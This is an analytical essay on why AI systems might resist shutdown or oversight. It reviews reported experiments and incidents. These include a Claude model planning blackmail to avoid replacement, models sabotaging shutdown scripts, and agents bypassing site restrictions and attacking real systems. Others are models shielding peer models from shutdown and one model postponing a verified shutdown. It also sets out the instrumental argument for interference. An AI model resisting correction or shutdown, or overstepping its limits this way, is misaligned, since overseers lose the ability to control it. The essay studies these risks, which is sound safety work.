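None of the versions changes this drive directly, because the designer adds or omits the bonus separately. A machine could still learn to like choosing, as people may do, though perhaps more slowly if a weak detector made the link between choice and reward harder to learn. But it might learn that link through ordinary reward learning anyway. A designer worried about autonomy would do better to leave out the bonus and then test whether the machine still gives something up for choices that bring it no benefit.

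### Distress at losing control

There is some evidence that a state resembling distress can make an AI system resist oversight. Blockport's *Anthropic probed Claude AI that planned blackmail, cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they labelled "desperation". It rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. In one test, the model read that its fictional employer would soon replace it and drafted a plan to blackmail an executive.

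The pattern doesn't show that the model felt anything. It also had the opposite effect to the rats' stress response, which makes them less likely to fight or flee, possibly because language models learn from human writing, in which desperate people often take extreme measures. A brain-like AGI might first show alarm and later become passive. Even an intact circuit wouldn't prevent the alarm, because the regions that first respond to a threat are just as active in rats that have control.

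An intact circuit should shorten the machine's distress when it has control, and a history of control should protect it later, even during a shutdown it can't prevent. Removing only the detector would prolong the distress, so the machine might resist harder at first and less once it became passive. Weakening the circuit would have effects between these two. Removing the stress response would probably reduce distress the most, but it might not eliminate fear, since rats with raphe damage were still afraid.

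### Persistence learned in training

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company described most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. When a university's analysis tool returned an error, one model exploited a flaw in the server to complete its calculation. Another model twice reached public data without paying the usual fee. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that some of the sites belonged to government agencies and that Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

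Not every case was persistence. Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page, which looks like a mistake about the website. None of these models was trying to avoid shutdown, but a model that gets round a limit its overseers set is still resisting oversight.

Some of this persistence seems to come from training. Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. If an environment rewards only the finished task, a model gets the same reward for a workaround as for a permitted solution, and no reward for stopping to report the problem.

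Rewarding persistence less would also make the model less useful. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, points out that an agent that gives up after a setback is no use for a long project, but an agent that treats human intervention as another setback will try to overcome the intervention too. Developers want a model that keeps working on a difficult problem but stops when a human decides it should.

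The control detector can't distinguish an accidental obstacle from one that someone put there deliberately. A door might not open because it is stuck or because someone has locked it. If pushing makes no difference, the contingency is zero in both cases, and if a hard enough push works, it is positive in both. The machine therefore can't use the detector to identify which door it should leave alone.

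Changing the circuit would therefore affect persistence with both kinds of door. Rats that have had control push harder, so an intact circuit could add to whatever persistence training had produced. Removing the stress response would remove something that eventually stops a machine when it is making no progress. Removing the detector or weakening the circuit would make the machine give up sooner, but perhaps not soon enough, since the model that worked around the university's error did so within a single task.

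Some earlier incidents give more reason to think a machine can learn the distinction. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes cybersecurity tests in which Claude models attacked real systems. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. According to Forkast, it did not stop in any of them, even after recognising that the systems were real. An internal research model was just as willing to keep trying at first, but after compromising one organisation, it stopped without prompting because it concluded that the system belonged to a real target.

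### The instrumental argument

A machine could also resist calmly, with no fondness for control and no habit of pushing past obstacles, because it has worked out that stopping would prevent it from reaching its goal. Researchers call this instrumental reasoning, because staying on is an instrument for getting something else. The argument needs five premises:

1. The agent has a goal that it can still do something to advance.
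2. It will achieve less of that goal if people stop it.
3. It could do something that makes them less likely to stop it.
4. It knows that stopping would set back its goal and that it could interfere.
5. Nothing else it cares about outweighs the gain.

An ordinary chess program has the goal of winning, and it would fail if somebody unplugged it halfway through a game. But none of its moves affects the plug, so it has no way to resist. An AGI with access to its company's computers and email might have several ways to resist being shut down.

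The premises fit into one line. Let V be the extra value the agent expects from staying on, and let c be everything it would lose by interfering, including any value it places on obeying people. Let Δp be the amount by which interfering raises its chance of staying on. The agent interferes if

Δp × V > c

Δp is how much interfering changes the chance of staying on, so the argument needs an estimate of control. It also needs a goal, which supplies V. It has no term for stress or for liking control, although a drive for autonomy would increase V.

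Suppose V is 100 and Δp is 0.3. The agent then expects to gain 30 by interfering, so it will interfere if c is below 30. Halving Δp would reduce the gain to 15. An agent whose c was 20 would then no longer interfere, but agents whose c was 5 or 50 would behave as before. Lowering the agent's estimate of control therefore helps only when the decision was already fairly close. Raising c enough would prevent interference whatever the agent knows about its off switch, but none of the versions of the circuit changes c.

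Removing the detector might not even lower Δp for long, since a competent agent would probably relearn much of what its actions can do.

| Source of resistance | Detector removed, stress response kept | Both removed | Circuit weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive for autonomy | No direct change | No direct change | No direct change |
| Distress at losing control | More, and for longer | Less | Somewhat more |
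| Learned persistence | Less after many setbacks | More when nothing works | Less, perhaps suddenly |
| Reasoning about the goal | Little change once the machine relearns what it controls | Little change once the machine relearns what it controls | Little change unless the estimate falls very low |

*Each entry compares the machine with one whose circuit is intact. All are inferences from animals, models and theory.*

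### How many goals favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019, published 2021) proved that in a simplified world, most goals, not just a few unusual ones, give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. That world has a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and the agent always acts optimally for those rewards. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

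They define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to get what it wants from there, over many possible sets of rewards:

power(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the current state s, which the agent can no longer affect, and V*(s) is the most reward it could collect from s onwards. As before, γ is how heavily the agent weights later rewards. The fraction at the front converts the long-run total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off for good has a power of 1/2, because it gets the same random reward at every step and that reward averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

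The main result concerns agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run, and so only about where they end up. Suppose such an agent can end up off, in room A or in room B, and the three are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order. Being off is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms is worth the most in the other four. With nine rooms, being off would be best in only a tenth of the orders. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for any set of rewards and any one end state, at least as many ways of assigning those rewards to the states favour ending up elsewhere as favour that state. Since an agent can't go anywhere else after shutdown, agents that act optimally tend to avoid it.

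Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real agents rarely act optimally and usually can't see the whole state of the world. They also note that developers choose rewards deliberately rather than at random.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases a stronger objection on the shuffling. An agent acts on the values it has, so we can infer little about what it will do from the number of other values it might have had. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most shuffles of Thorstad's values would favour harming her, but that doesn't make Thorstad likely to do it. Training similarly gives an agent some values and not others.

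Thorstad also shows that the count is easy to change. Suppose there are ten rooms, and the off state is replaced with a "Dreamland" of 20 connected states, which the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Two thirds of the possible orders then put the best state in Dreamland. Either developers can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much like being off, in which case counting states doesn't tell us much about shutdown either.

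Thorstad also objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which is far less than permanently taking power from humanity. This objection matters less here because an AI could resist oversight without wanting to take power.

Others accept part of the argument. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards certain choices, such as leaving less to chance and preserving their desires. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But we often need to know an agent's goals to tell which of its options gives it more power, so the idea may not predict much unless the agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that almost any goal gives an agent an incentive against human override, concedes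 that an incentive of unknown size isn't a prediction.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, a rational agent could accept retraining that changed its goals but still object to a shutdown that interrupted its work.

These criticisms weaken predictions about agents whose goals nobody knows. They apply less when a developer gives an AGI a six-month project, because the developer then knows one of its goals, and shutting the AGI down in the third month would plainly interfere with that goal. It remains unclear how much else the AGI cares about. As Thorstad says, money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people don't rob banks, because they care about other things too. In the formula, such people have a high c.

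### Language models told to stop

Resistance needs neither the control circuit nor its stress response, since some language models resist shutdown and have neither. The best-known evidence comes from more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research. The models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down.

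Chin reports that in early trials, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100, while the Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. The researchers later made the instruction stricter and said it took priority over everything else. This lowered resistance in most models, but Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%.

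One objection is that the models' orders conflicted, because they had to finish the problems and also accept a shutdown that would prevent this. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this objection in a similar setup with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The team counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, which is stricter than counting only sabotage.

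| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown matters more than the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

*Each row covers about 1,000 runs.*

The clearer instructions also stopped o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, from resisting shutdown. Neither resisted in 500 runs each, though no failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Gemini's written reasoning often included the possibility that getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle.

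A model that valued staying on for its own sake, or that became distressed at the prospect of shutdown, should have resisted even after finishing the task. Gemini never did, which fits persistence or reasoning about the goal much better. One commenter on the post argued that the instrumental argument predicts this result, since a model that resists in order to finish its task is treating shutdown as an obstacle to a goal. That seems right. The experiment counts against a survival drive in these models but not against the instrumental argument, although it shows that a clear instruction can outweigh the incentive to resist.

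Ambiguous instructions don't explain all of the resistance. The DeepMind team didn't test Grok 4, and it found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than its own. Chin reports that models in the Palisade study resisted more when told that they would never run again. In separate Anthropic tests, most models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement even when they had no explicit goal. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation and how much from faulty reasoning or suspicion of the setup.

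*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use, and the review covers systems only up to mid-2025.

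Some results don't fit any of the four sources. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown, although the prompts didn't stress the importance of finishing a task. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had worked well with. Protecting another model doesn't obviously serve a model's own autonomy or its task. Perhaps the models were imitating human loyalty. If a brain-like AGI had human social instincts, it might have a similar reason to resist, and none of the changes to the control circuit would remove that reason.

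### Newer models

The largest recent test suggests that newer models usually stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of software work, including real sessions between developers and AI systems. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models and gave each model a way to check that a request came from its operator. Across the three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of the time. For two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the rate was at most 0.3% on every set.

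The check made a large difference. Biyani and colleagues had first run a smaller version without it on two of the sets. They also planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The right response to these requests was to carry on.

| Model | Didn't stop, check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
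| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

*All figures come from Terminal-Bench 2, the set of tasks with the most failures to comply.*

Claude Fable 5 looks quite resistant without the check and completely compliant with it, so much of its apparent resistance may have been reasonable doubt about who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient in both conditions, but without the check it also stopped for most of the fake requests, so anyone who could slip text into its files could have switched it off.

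Models sometimes resisted even after confirming that a request was genuine. These cases made up 61% of the failures to comply in the real developer sessions. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. When warned that the budget was nearly used up and ordered to stop, the model sometimes hurried to finish instead.

Biyani and colleagues point out that the tests would score a model as fully compliant even if it persuaded its operator never to send a shutdown request. The tests also covered only goals that came from the task, not goals a model might have picked up in training.

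Training can reduce resistance without any change to a control circuit. Chin reports that Anthropic cut the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19% by training Claude on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI, and that recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test. In the formula, this training may have raised c. The training doesn't seem to have removed every reason to misbehave, because Anthropic has since documented other failures in its tests, including one model altering records and another hiding a code change.

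### Passive or cooperative

Oversight requires more of an AGI than not fighting its off switch. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines resisting shutdown in detail and contrasts it with graceful acceptance, which includes helping to wrap up the work and hand it over. A machine that is passive because it has given up might not resist shutdown, but it might not help with these tasks either, so passivity alone may not make it safe.

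Suppose an AGI is moving a hospital's records to a new system when its operators tell it to stop. A cooperative AGI would continue only until it could stop without losing any records, then report which ones had moved and that some dates were wrong. A passive one might leave the records split between two systems and not mention the dates. The operators could switch it off without resistance, but the patients would be worse off than if it had worked for another minute.

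Sometimes a machine has to act for a shutdown to happen. In the DeepMind experiment, shutdown came only when Gemini asked for the next problem. In some runs it didn't ask, because it treated doing nothing as accepting the shutdown, and so it stayed on. The team had to tell it to keep asking. In their tests, Biyani and colleagues recorded an empty reply as no decision, neither compliance nor resistance. A machine that had given up might often end up in that category.

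Correcting an AGI takes even more cooperation than shutting it down. Its developers might ask it to explain its reasoning, repeat the task under different conditions, or look for similar mistakes elsewhere, so that they can find out why it made a mistake. A passive AGI might do this badly or not at all. If it behaved like a stressed rat, it would also be slow to learn what the developers then tried to teach it.

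Passivity also sets in late, and resetting the machine's stress level to make it useful again would restore its ability to resist. Relying on passivity for safety would therefore mean keeping the machine barely able to work.

There is still a reasonable case for making a model less persistent and less distressed without making it passive. In 26% to 34% of the failures to comply in Biyani and colleagues' tests, depending on the set of tasks, the model said that the task came first or that it had nearly finished. If a less persistent model had stopped in all those cases, resistance would have fallen by roughly a quarter to a third. This estimate is rough because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and in one set of tasks the models gave no reason for about half the failures. A less persistent model might also have avoided some of the incidents in Anthropic's October report, and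 the "desperation" result suggests that less distress would help too.

Removing the stress response should reduce distress but make the machine more persistent when nothing it tries works. Weakening the circuit should reduce persistence but could add distress. Neither change would do much to stop a machine from resisting shutdown if it had calmly worked out that it could achieve more by staying on.

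A designer could get the benefit of less persistence with fewer drawbacks by rewarding the machine for stopping at restrictions and reporting them. Unlike a change to the circuit, this could teach it to treat a locked door differently from a stuck one. The machine would have to learn to recognise restrictions it hadn't seen in training. It might sometimes stop when it didn't need to, but its overseers would at least learn from its report why it had stopped.
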